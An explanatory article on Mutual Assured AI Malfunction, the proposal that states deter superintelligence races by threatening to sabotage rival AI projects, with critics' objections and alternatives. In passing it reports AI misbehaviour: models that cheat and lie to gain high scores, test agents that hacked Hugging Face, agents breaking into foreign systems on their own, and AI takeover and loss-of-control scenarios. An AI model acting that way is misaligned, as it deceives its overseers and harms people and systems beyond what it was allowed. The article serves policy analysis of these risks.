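# Sabotage deterrence between AI powers: how it could escalate to war, and the proposed ways out

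## Sabotage as a deterrent between AI powers

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete in artificial intelligence (AI). A state that tries to use AI to dominate the others should expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The argument is that this expectation may be enough to keep the state from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced the name in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models.

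Their concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, so the debate is about what governments would do if one of them seemed close to building it. Some writers are concerned about an earlier threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The term "maiming attack" covers any act meant to disable or degrade a rival's AI project, whether by covert tampering or by missile.

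### Why a rival's project could look like a threat to survival

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes the case for alarm when a state builds superintelligence. That state could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the superintelligence, or every state's security, including its own, if it loses control.

The first danger is domination. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) ask what a state could do if it alone had superhuman scientists and engineers. They mention better missile defences, new drones and destructive cyberweapons, but they put more weight on speed, because such a state could invent and field weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. If one of those inventions could stop a nuclear counter-attack, rivals' nuclear arsenals would no longer protect them. The end point is a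 strategic monopoly, in which one state completely dominates all others, including those with nuclear deterrents. States have lived with large gaps in military strength before, though it harmed them, but Hendrycks and Khoja think they could not live with this one.

The case for deterrence depends heavily on how large a lead in AI can become. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, note that the United States and China are probably only months apart, and they question whether either could gain a decisive advantage. The reply to them relies on what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous research in which AIs collectively design the next generation of AIs. If machines did the research at machine speed, a head start of a few months might be worth far more than a few months of human work. As support, Hendrycks and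 Khoja cite the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This is rather weak evidence that a recursion would work, since it comes from people whose business plans assume it. It is better evidence that a rival government could hardly plan on the companies being wrong, which is the narrower point that matters to deterrence. Donald Trump has said that "Whoever wins AI wins", which Kluth quotes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* as the American side of the race. Analysts in Beijing can read that remark too, though it does not amount to a doctrine.

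Loss of control is the other half of the dilemma. During a recursion, people would give AI systems wide freedom to design their successors, with little supervision, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a state's allies would then have reason to be afraid. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) gives a personal estimate that the chance of an AI takeover is roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year, hopes people will do better than that, but he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He points to current training methods, which yield models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He also cites a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging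 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, though the agents were not aiming for a full takeover.

The threats of domination and loss of control call for different remedies. Domination depends on what the leading state intends, so that state can at least try to promise restraint. But once it has the power to dominate, nothing compels it to keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is why Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would be reassured by American promises. Good intentions don't prevent loss of control, because the danger comes from the developer's haste or limited skill. A rival would want evidence that the developer is working safely, or a halt to the work.

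The leader might also keep control of its AI and harm nobody. The argument allows for this outcome and assumes only that a rival would be unwilling to stake its survival on it.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) describes the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, so neither had anything to gain by striking first. Kluth recalls that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer compared the two countries in 1953 to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life.

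Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a counterpart for AI, in which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage. They argue that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and that rivals have strong reasons to do it, and they conclude that the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone has announced a policy. A later essay by Hendrycks and Khoja uses the term slightly differently. It describes unstructured sabotage as the default, and MAIM as what states could make of it with agreed rules, better communication and inspection. The name therefore covers both a prediction about how states will behave and a proposal for how they should, and someone may accept the prediction while rejecting the proposal.

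The chief difference from MAD lies in timing. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an enemy has attacked it. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, though the rival may not have attacked anyone. Strategists distinguish here between two ways of deterring:

- Deterrence by punishment persuades an adversary that an act will cost more than it is worth. A missile submarine that can fire back after its home country lies in ruins deters in this way.
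- Deterrence by denial persuades an adversary that the act will fail. Air defences so dense that few bombers would reach their targets are an example.

MAD deters purely by threatening punishment, while MAIM deters mostly by denial. The saboteur therefore need not be identifiable, because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it never learns who did the damage. Nor does the saboteur need a force that can survive a first strike. But denial hurts less than punishment. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, and his colleagues object that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or suffers a maiming attack, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still forces a racing state to spend heavily on protection, and that a state that continues despite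 milder sabotage has at least revealed its intentions. That reply is fair, but it defends MAIM as a source of delay and information, which is a more modest claim than deterrence.

Timing also changes what a government has to know. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but a government that practises MAIM must judge, early enough to act, how near a foreign laboratory is to a breakthrough and whether that breakthrough would be dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, criticises MAIM because rivals can see little of each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race for superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. They also expect MAIM to be needed for less time than MAD has been, only for some years until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify.

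A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. A pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still argue over how imminent the Arab attack was. Most international lawyers are far more tolerant of pre-emption than of prevention. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the accurate term, preventive sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja instead write "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which was also prevention by these definitions.

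### What there is to attack

Developing an advanced AI model requires large physical facilities. The work runs on specialised chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that the hardware for a leading project costs billions of dollars. The chips sit in data centers, which are so large and produce so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Developers also cannot move them at short notice to protect them from attack. A conventional data center may cover about 100,000 square feet, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*, and those for advanced AI can be much larger.

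A data center needs steady electricity, cooling and fast network connections. Mint notes that damage to the power distribution or the cooling can shut a site down while its servers remain intact. An attacker therefore doesn't have to reach the chips, and some of this equipment is outside the site's fence. A power station may supply a nearby town too, in which case an attack on the AI project is also an attack on civilians.

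Other targets are less visible. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its abilities, are stored in a file that a spy can copy and a saboteur can corrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". Foreign intelligence services also have reason to target staff, who have the know-how and, in some cases, access to everything else. The data that AI systems use is another target, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues for military systems.

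Chip factories are at the far end of the supply chain. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, and most of that production is in Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply for months or years. Attacking the factories would be slow to affect a project that already has its chips, and it would harm a third party as well as all the factories' customers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers abroad may similarly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, and the host country would then be drawn into the dispute. The choice of target therefore strongly affects who is harmed and how serious the attack seems.

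### Escalation, thresholds and off-ramps

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, for example, both sides widened their attacks during 2026 from refineries and ports to the warehouses of online retailers, and then to computing sites. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that Volodymyr Zelensky called one Ukrainian strike on a Russian data center "our tit-for-tat response".

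This kind of escalation is deliberate, but escalation can also be unintended. Kluth cites the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to light one, since both would burn, but either may raise the risk of fire by provocation or by mistake. In one such mistake, according to Homeland Security Newswire, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

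A threshold is a line both sides recognise between kinds of hostile act, and crossing it changes the response. In the report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, suggests that cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, whereas bombing "would cross a major threshold" (quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on an escalation ladder that ranks such acts.

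An off-ramp is a measure that lets rivals avoid, limit or end an escalating confrontation. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 could become one. It would have to handle the situation that the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If an American company's AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese systems on their own, he says, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

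### The question in late 2026

When *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, an attack on a data center was largely hypothetical. Since then Iranian drones have struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf, and in October 2026 Ukraine hit three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex in four days, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). One of them housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI model. These strikes came during wars already under way, so it remains unclear whether a state at peace would start a conflict with one. Meanwhile the two leading AI powers have begun to talk. In September they agreed to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), although the White House uses "super intelligence"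 to mean AI in general. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, the US Treasury Secretary said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

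There are three main positions on what to do about sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that threats of sabotage, once states have organized them and backed them with inspections, can discourage a race to superintelligence and so help keep the peace. Critics such as Rehman and colleagues regard the threat as "unilateral and coercive" and favor restraint instead, along with resilience against whatever a rival's AI might do. Stokes wants the United States to keep the option of sabotage, and of bombing as a last resort, in case China reaches AGI first.

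Stokes and the advocates of MAIM would both threaten AI projects, but they disagree about when. Stokes would use AGI as the trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja call that threshold "vacuous", too vague for a rival to know what it must not do, and would tie the most serious threats to an intelligence recursion.

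## The case that threats of sabotage can keep the peace

The case for MAIM rests on the claims that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and that the projects likely to produce one are easy to spot and disrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments will threaten each other's AI projects once officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and that these threats will leave little reason to seek an AI monopoly.

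### What a superpower would not accept

Not every dangerous AI would provoke sabotage. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks says that AI able to help make biological weapons would worry superpowers mainly because terrorists might use it, so they would have reason to cooperate in restricting it. He thinks AI that could locate submarines at sea or track mobile missile launchers would be more destabilising, because states rely on both to retaliate after a first strike. A superintelligence might give its owner several such advances. Hendrycks says that anyone who expects rivals to tolerate this has to bet that few breakthroughs remain to be made.

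The gap might also open quickly. Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers suddenly gaining 100,000 AI researchers that work at 100 times human speed. He uses these numbers only to illustrate why he thinks superintelligence might arrive within about a year of the start of such a process. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), his post announcing the paper, he grants that getting around nuclear deterrence is "a high bar". If weapons improved slowly, rivals would have time to respond in kind.

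### What it could do about it

A rival also needs the means to find and stop a project. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that no state could keep a modern Manhattan Project secret, since satellite images would show the site and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished. A rival's options then range from espionage and covert sabotage by hackers or insiders, to open cyberattack, to bombing. The precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. A developer would have to guard against all these threats at once, which Hendrycks and Khoja argue would make it less competitive.

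One reader of Hendrycks's post replied that cyberattacks never reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of large data center campuses. If so, a saboteur would have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would raise the risk of discovery.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. A developer would then have to satisfy the most nervous government capable of sabotage, which makes the threat formidable. But one government's misjudgment is also enough to start an attack.

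Hendrycks cites power grids as a precedent. He says China could probably take down an American grid without great difficulty, but the United States would probably do the same in return, and neither country has an interest in wrecking the other's economy. The example shows that shared vulnerability can restrain states. But it involves the threat of punishment, so it does not show whether deterrence by denial works.

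### Why the authors call it the default

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because it requires no lengthy treaty negotiations. They argue that rivals only need to recognise that they can already disable each other's AI projects.

Governments had not yet recognized this when the paper came out. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea. He expected this to change as more officials came to share a view common in San Francisco, that AI may automate much of the economy within the decade. The "default" is thus a forecast of what governments will do once they accept that view.

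A reader who chose *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* for the curated list of the forum where it was posted praised the paper's candour, but complained that it presents what its authors want as inevitable, as if to make it come true. The complaint has some merit. A deterrent works only on people who believe in it, so the claim that everyone will come to expect sabotage is partly an attempt to make them expect it. The forecast may still be right, but the authors' confidence is poor evidence for it.

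### Burying and hardening data centers

A determined state might try to protect its data center by building it deep underground, since Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground site from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise have bought chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is also much harder than cooling a small one, and refitting the bunker would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. The bunker would not keep out hackers or a disloyal employee. Rivals could also sabotage the site during the long construction, or threaten something else that the state values before the site opened.

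A bunker's price of several hundred billion dollars might not deter a superpower that thinks its survival depends on winning. The delay is a better argument against building underground, since a state that spends years digging may fall behind one that builds above ground. But if MAIM works and others stop racing, the delay becomes much less of a disadvantage, and states would be more tempted to dig.

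The proposed answer is a formal understanding that nobody will fortify, because even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew.

Hendrycks similarly recommends, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, that AI developers protect themselves against insiders and non-state groups, but he considers security against a superpower much less crucial. He doubts that American companies could achieve it without crippling themselves, since many of their top researchers are Chinese citizens and many others couldn't get a security clearance. He also thinks very strong secrecy would make the standoff less stable. American officials may find this advice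 hard to accept, because it would leave some of their country's most valuable technology within reach of Chinese intelligence.

### The case against a Manhattan Project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the proposal as a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, a more ambitious goal than the AGI the commission named. They picture the government gathering AI chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, in a desert compound in the US that satellites could easily observe and China would have strong reason to attack.

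A branching diagram in the paper shows how such a project might end. If China sabotages it, the two countries escalate. If China lets it go ahead, one of the two countries pulls ahead and begins an intelligence recursion. If the recursion escapes control, it kills everyone, whichever country started it. If the leader keeps control and obtains a superweapon, it crushes the other country. If an American recursion stays under control but produces no superweapon, the balance of power shifts little. The authors still expect escalation in that case, because Beijing would condemn the attempt at dominance. They call extreme escalation the typical outcome, though the diagram gives no probabilities.

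In the branch where China sabotages the project, sabotage leads straight to escalation, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' expectation elsewhere that some kinds of cyberattack would cause minimal diplomatic fallout. Both could be true if the United States had staked so much on the project that it would not give it up after a setback. But deterrence would already have failed by then, so the peace depends on nobody starting such a project.

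*Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that a race could lead officials to accept far greater risks. By its account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Officials who see losing to a rival as the worst possible outcome might accept a risk of ten per cent or more of losing control of an AI.

The US government has since made the comparison itself, in a November 2025 executive order launching a programme called the Genesis Mission. The order likened the programme's task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). It concerns the use of AI in scientific research and does not create the crash programme that the commission wanted. Still, the government probably would not have made the comparison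 if it were worried about provoking sabotage.

### The case against a voluntary pause

Hendrycks and colleagues are equally doubtful about a voluntary moratorium, under which the major powers would halt AI development immediately or once tests revealed a dangerous capability such as hacking. Armed forces want exactly those capabilities. Without a way to verify that others had stopped, each side would fear secret work by the other and carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that some states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Their diagram comparing MAIM with MAD therefore classes both mutual disarmament and any bid for dominance as unstable.

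Hendrycks and Khoja do not rule out an agreed halt, but they think threats of sabotage have to come first. They argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

However, the argument from verification also counts against sabotage deterrence, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival has broken a moratorium will also struggle to tell when to sabotage that rival's AI projects. The authors could answer that espionage would supply the missing information, but it would also help to police a moratorium. Their stronger point against a voluntary pause is that detecting a violation achieves little if nobody is prepared to act on it.

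### Better cyber options and other safeguards

A threat to bomb a foreign data center may not be believable, because a government might be unwilling to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to become better at disrupting AI projects by cyberattack. This would make the threat of sabotage more credible and kinetic strikes, such as bombing, unnecessary. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that such strikes would be "pretty needless". Hendrycks and colleagues add that the results of AI training are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so a developer may not realise that anyone has interfered.

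But a developer who blames bad luck for the effects of sabotage learns nothing about its rival's resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed, which works only if the state recognizes the sabotage. The covert methods least likely to start a fight therefore give the weakest warning.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several other measures to keep sabotage from growing into a wider conflict:

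- States should make clear how they rank acts of sabotage and that they are ready to use them, so that nobody misreads a limited attack.
- They should build large data centers in remote places, so that an attack on one does not endanger a city.
- They should use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections of each other's projects, which would help them to spare data centers that merely run consumer services.
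- AI systems could carry out some inspections and report only whether a site complies, which would protect its secrets.
- Rivals could set up joint off-switches for AI projects, as an alternative to sabotage by one state alone.
- Governments should stop the smuggling of AI chips to rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats may not deter.

### The restatement of September 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in a September 2025 essay, which Khoja said perhaps argued for deterrence better than the original paper. The paper had said that stability requires only that states recognise their situation. The essay's biggest change is its warning that escalation between rational states is "unavoidable" without cooperative measures. Hendrycks and Khoja have not abandoned the earlier view, since they still maintain that their proposals would help states that act alone. But they concede that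 a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

Hendrycks and Khoja also rely less on the nuclear comparison. The paper had explained the stability of MAIM by a parallel with MAD, whereas the essay treats the parallel as a teaching aid and bases its case on features of AI. The essay also sets a lower standard for success. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a state goes on racing, threats tied to the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. The wording shifts slightly as well, since *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* had warned that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while the essay mostly describes states threatening to do so.

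Hendrycks and Khoja argue more boldly that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make threatening sabotage a legitimate form of self-defence. They admit that few people see it that way yet, but they expect norms to change as officials understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Their essay leaves out remote siting and joint off-switches, though a short reply to critics didn't need to repeat every proposal.

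### A standoff with an end

Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary. They expect that states will want the benefits of more capable AI and will accept inspection so they can pursue those benefits without being sabotaged. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that rivals might eventually permit a superintelligence if the project were multilateral or clearly shared its benefits. Until then, he expects rivals to compete in fields such as robotics, chips and drones.

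The authors also foresee developers needing less computing power and fewer central sites, which would make projects harder to find and disable and so weaken the threat of sabotage. They suggest that inspection by AI could still help then, but they call the technology speculative.

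## The case for restraint and resilience instead of threats

Most critics of MAIM also fear a race to superintelligence, but they doubt that threats of sabotage would prevent one, and some expect the threats to start a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) answered the original paper within the month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Wildeford and Delaney took up some of their points in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and argued that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work.

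### Where the argument could break

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later went through the argument step by step. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete. He breaks the case for MAIM into three claims:

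1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Two separate conclusions may follow. The descriptive one is that threats or attacks will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The normative one is that people should try to get both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, because that is the safest likely route to superintelligence.

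Delaney puts the first claim at about 70 per cent and the other two at about 60 per cent each, given the claims before them, which makes the descriptive conclusion about 25 per cent likely. These are one researcher's personal estimates, but they also have an implication he does not discuss. The first two claims together are 42 per cent likely, which leaves about a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to yield. The United States might then carry on in better-protected sites without a war, but this is the situation in which a war would be most likely to start.

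Delaney's 25 per cent is also not the chance that deterrence works, because his second claim requires actual attacks. The figure leaves out the possibility that the United States holds back because it expects to be attacked. Delaney mentions this possibility, which is the outcome MAIM is mainly meant to produce.

Critics of the first claim question the size of the lead and whether an intelligence recursion would widen it. Wildeford and Delaney add that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A reader defending MAIM replied beneath their essay that theft is itself a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. The reply is sensible, and it suggests that a rival might prefer stealing models to destroying them as long as it could use what it stole.

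### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A government that threatens to sabotage a nuclear power has to consider how that power would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a warning that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might draw a nuclear response. The review's wording is vaguer, listing "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure, as circumstances in which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons. Chinese planners would have to guess whether crippling a data center counted. They might well decide that nuclear war was a greater danger than American dominance, which might never come.

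Delaney gives further reasons to doubt such threats. Nuclear deterrence has so far prevented any major direct conflict between nuclear-armed rivals, and China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile attack on a data center as an outrage, so nearly everyone would now consider a threat to bomb one illegitimate. The leading state could make any maiming attack riskier still by promising severe retaliation.

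Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with limited sabotage as a warning. In Delaney's version, China would start with cyberattacks and other small acts, leaving time to negotiate. He adds that a vague threat can still deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it is probably more careful than if it knew nobody would fire.

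This answers the objection for cyberattacks, since states already carry them out against each other, but it is a much weaker answer for bombing. A NATO country that shoots down a Russian jet is defending its own airspace, whereas a maiming attack would strike the rival's territory. The most believable attacks may also be too weak. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), observes that few cyberattacks have had a severe effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces.

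### Secret and hardened projects

If the leading state does believe the threat, it may decide to protect its project instead of stopping it. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could do this by hardening its data centers, committing to massive retaliation, and keeping rivals guessing about how far its AI had come and where to strike. They say this would be risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination between the rivals, and that it would keep a decisive American victory possible.

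Hardening AI projects against sabotage conflicts directly with MAIM. Delaney notes that a supporter of mutual sabotage should leave projects open enough for rivals to watch and hack, while a supporter of racing should harden them and spread training over many sites. A government that feared sabotage would have an obvious reason to do the latter.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that bunkers are slow and expensive to build. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney adds that states that value the standoff could agree to keep their chips in a few places and disclose how many they have and what the chips are doing. The answer about slowness and expense is fairly strong for now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity, with the highest level able to withstand the best-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three and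 could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

But even imperfect security could make the standoff more dangerous. A leading project could use its own AIs to find and repair flaws in its software, and closer surveillance could keep out disloyal staff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that missiles would still work after covert sabotage no longer did. A frightened rival would then have to choose between bombing and doing nothing. If they are right, any inspection agreement would probably have to come before security improved that much, because afterwards it could be backed only by a threat of open war.

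They also doubt that deterrence could do more than slow AI down. Better algorithms and hardware would eventually make huge data centers unnecessary, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

### Acting on bad information

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that nuclear deterrence depends on. An attack crosses a clear line, and the victim can see it coming, knows who is responsible, has forces that can survive it, and will very probably succeed in retaliating. Nuclear weapons are also hard to lose control of, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think AI clearly fails four of these conditions (the clear line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding) and may fail the other three.

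The list makes MAIM look somewhat weaker than it is. Attribution and surviving a first strike matter little when the aim is only to stop a project. The unclear line, poor visibility and lack of shared understanding are the most serious failures, because they could lead a government to attack by mistake.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine one such mistake. A government wrongly concludes that its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work, and fires missiles at the center. They also worry that deterrence works only on governments that already believe in it. They recall that in nuclear history there was always someone who didn't get the word, a phrase that goes back to President Kennedy's complaint when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis.

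Exercises that RAND ran in 2025 offer some evidence of how officials might behave. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in which analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials played the American president's crisis advisers. In the scenario, a new Chinese AI system was rapidly fixing the flaws the United States used to spy on Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telecoms companies, and the evidence suggested, but did not prove, that China was responsible. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use their remaining access before they lost it. But they had no reliable intelligence about what the system could do, and they could not tell whether China had ordered the attacks or an AI had escaped its operators' control.

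The scenario was fictional and the players took only the American side, so the exercises are weak evidence of how often real governments would do this. They are also some evidence against critics who say that nobody would carry out a threat of sabotage, since these players were quite willing to. Both worries could still be justified, because a threat that seems empty in calm times may be carried out in a panic. It would then have failed to deter anyone and still have led to an attack.

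MAIM's defenders reply that the most dangerous step would be easier to recognise. In another response to Wildeford and Delaney, one defender says that a recursion run by thousands of AIs would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. But Hendrycks and Khoja largely concede the critics' point when they say that escalation is unavoidable without cooperative measures. It is doubtful that two governments that could not agree to stop racing could agree on how to sabotage each other.

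### Compared with an open race

The dangers of deterrence are a reason to reject it only if something else would be safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare deterrence with a race to AGI. They define AGI more demandingly than most, as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They begin with the usual case for racing, a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. They then revise the payoffs, which are numbers that only rank the outcomes.

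| Outcome for one state | Payoff in the usual case for racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Haste lowers the payoff when both states race, because it makes several catastrophes more likely, including an AI takeover and preventive war, and leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. The payoff for racing alone also falls, because being first might not bring dominance. A state might need a large lead to dominate, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its work before it got that far ahead.

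Even with the revised numbers, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on a state being able to influence whether its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and that deterrence and cooperation can both reduce the temptation to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether an AI race or deterrence carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. A race might give militaries AI that can locate missiles and submarines, and leaders would have less time to think in a crisis. Deterrence would slow these developments, but it involves threats of attack. The two are similarly unsure about the risk of AI takeover. Deterrence would buy time for safety research, but it might also encourage states to build AIs that seek power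 to prevail over an adversary. They think deterrence deserves the most consideration when there is substantial evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is imminent, which is also when a false alarm would do the most harm.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, played once, both countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repetition is surprising, because it often helps rivals cooperate by letting each punish the other for cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers such as misaligned AI or the spread of the technology. The results depend on the payoffs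 he assumes. They lend some support both to Hendrycks and colleagues' forecast that sabotage is the default and to the critics' view that this default is a bad one.

We can't use a model to determine how much risk of war is worth accepting for a slower race. Delaney thinks the answer depends on how terrible a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one dominated by the United States. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of escalation to get one, while someone who fears nuclear winter above all would not.

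### AGI Rideout

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that threatens nobody's AI project. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should prepare to survive the arrival of advanced AI, whatever course it takes. Karl Mueller also co-wrote RAND's early criticism of MAIM and contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

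Under Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, the United States would make its AI industry and the systems that support it more resilient, so that an attack or other shock would not halt its progress. It would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that a rival that gained one would have less reason to expect an attack to succeed. The strategy aims to avoid disaster during the AI race and keep as many choices as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

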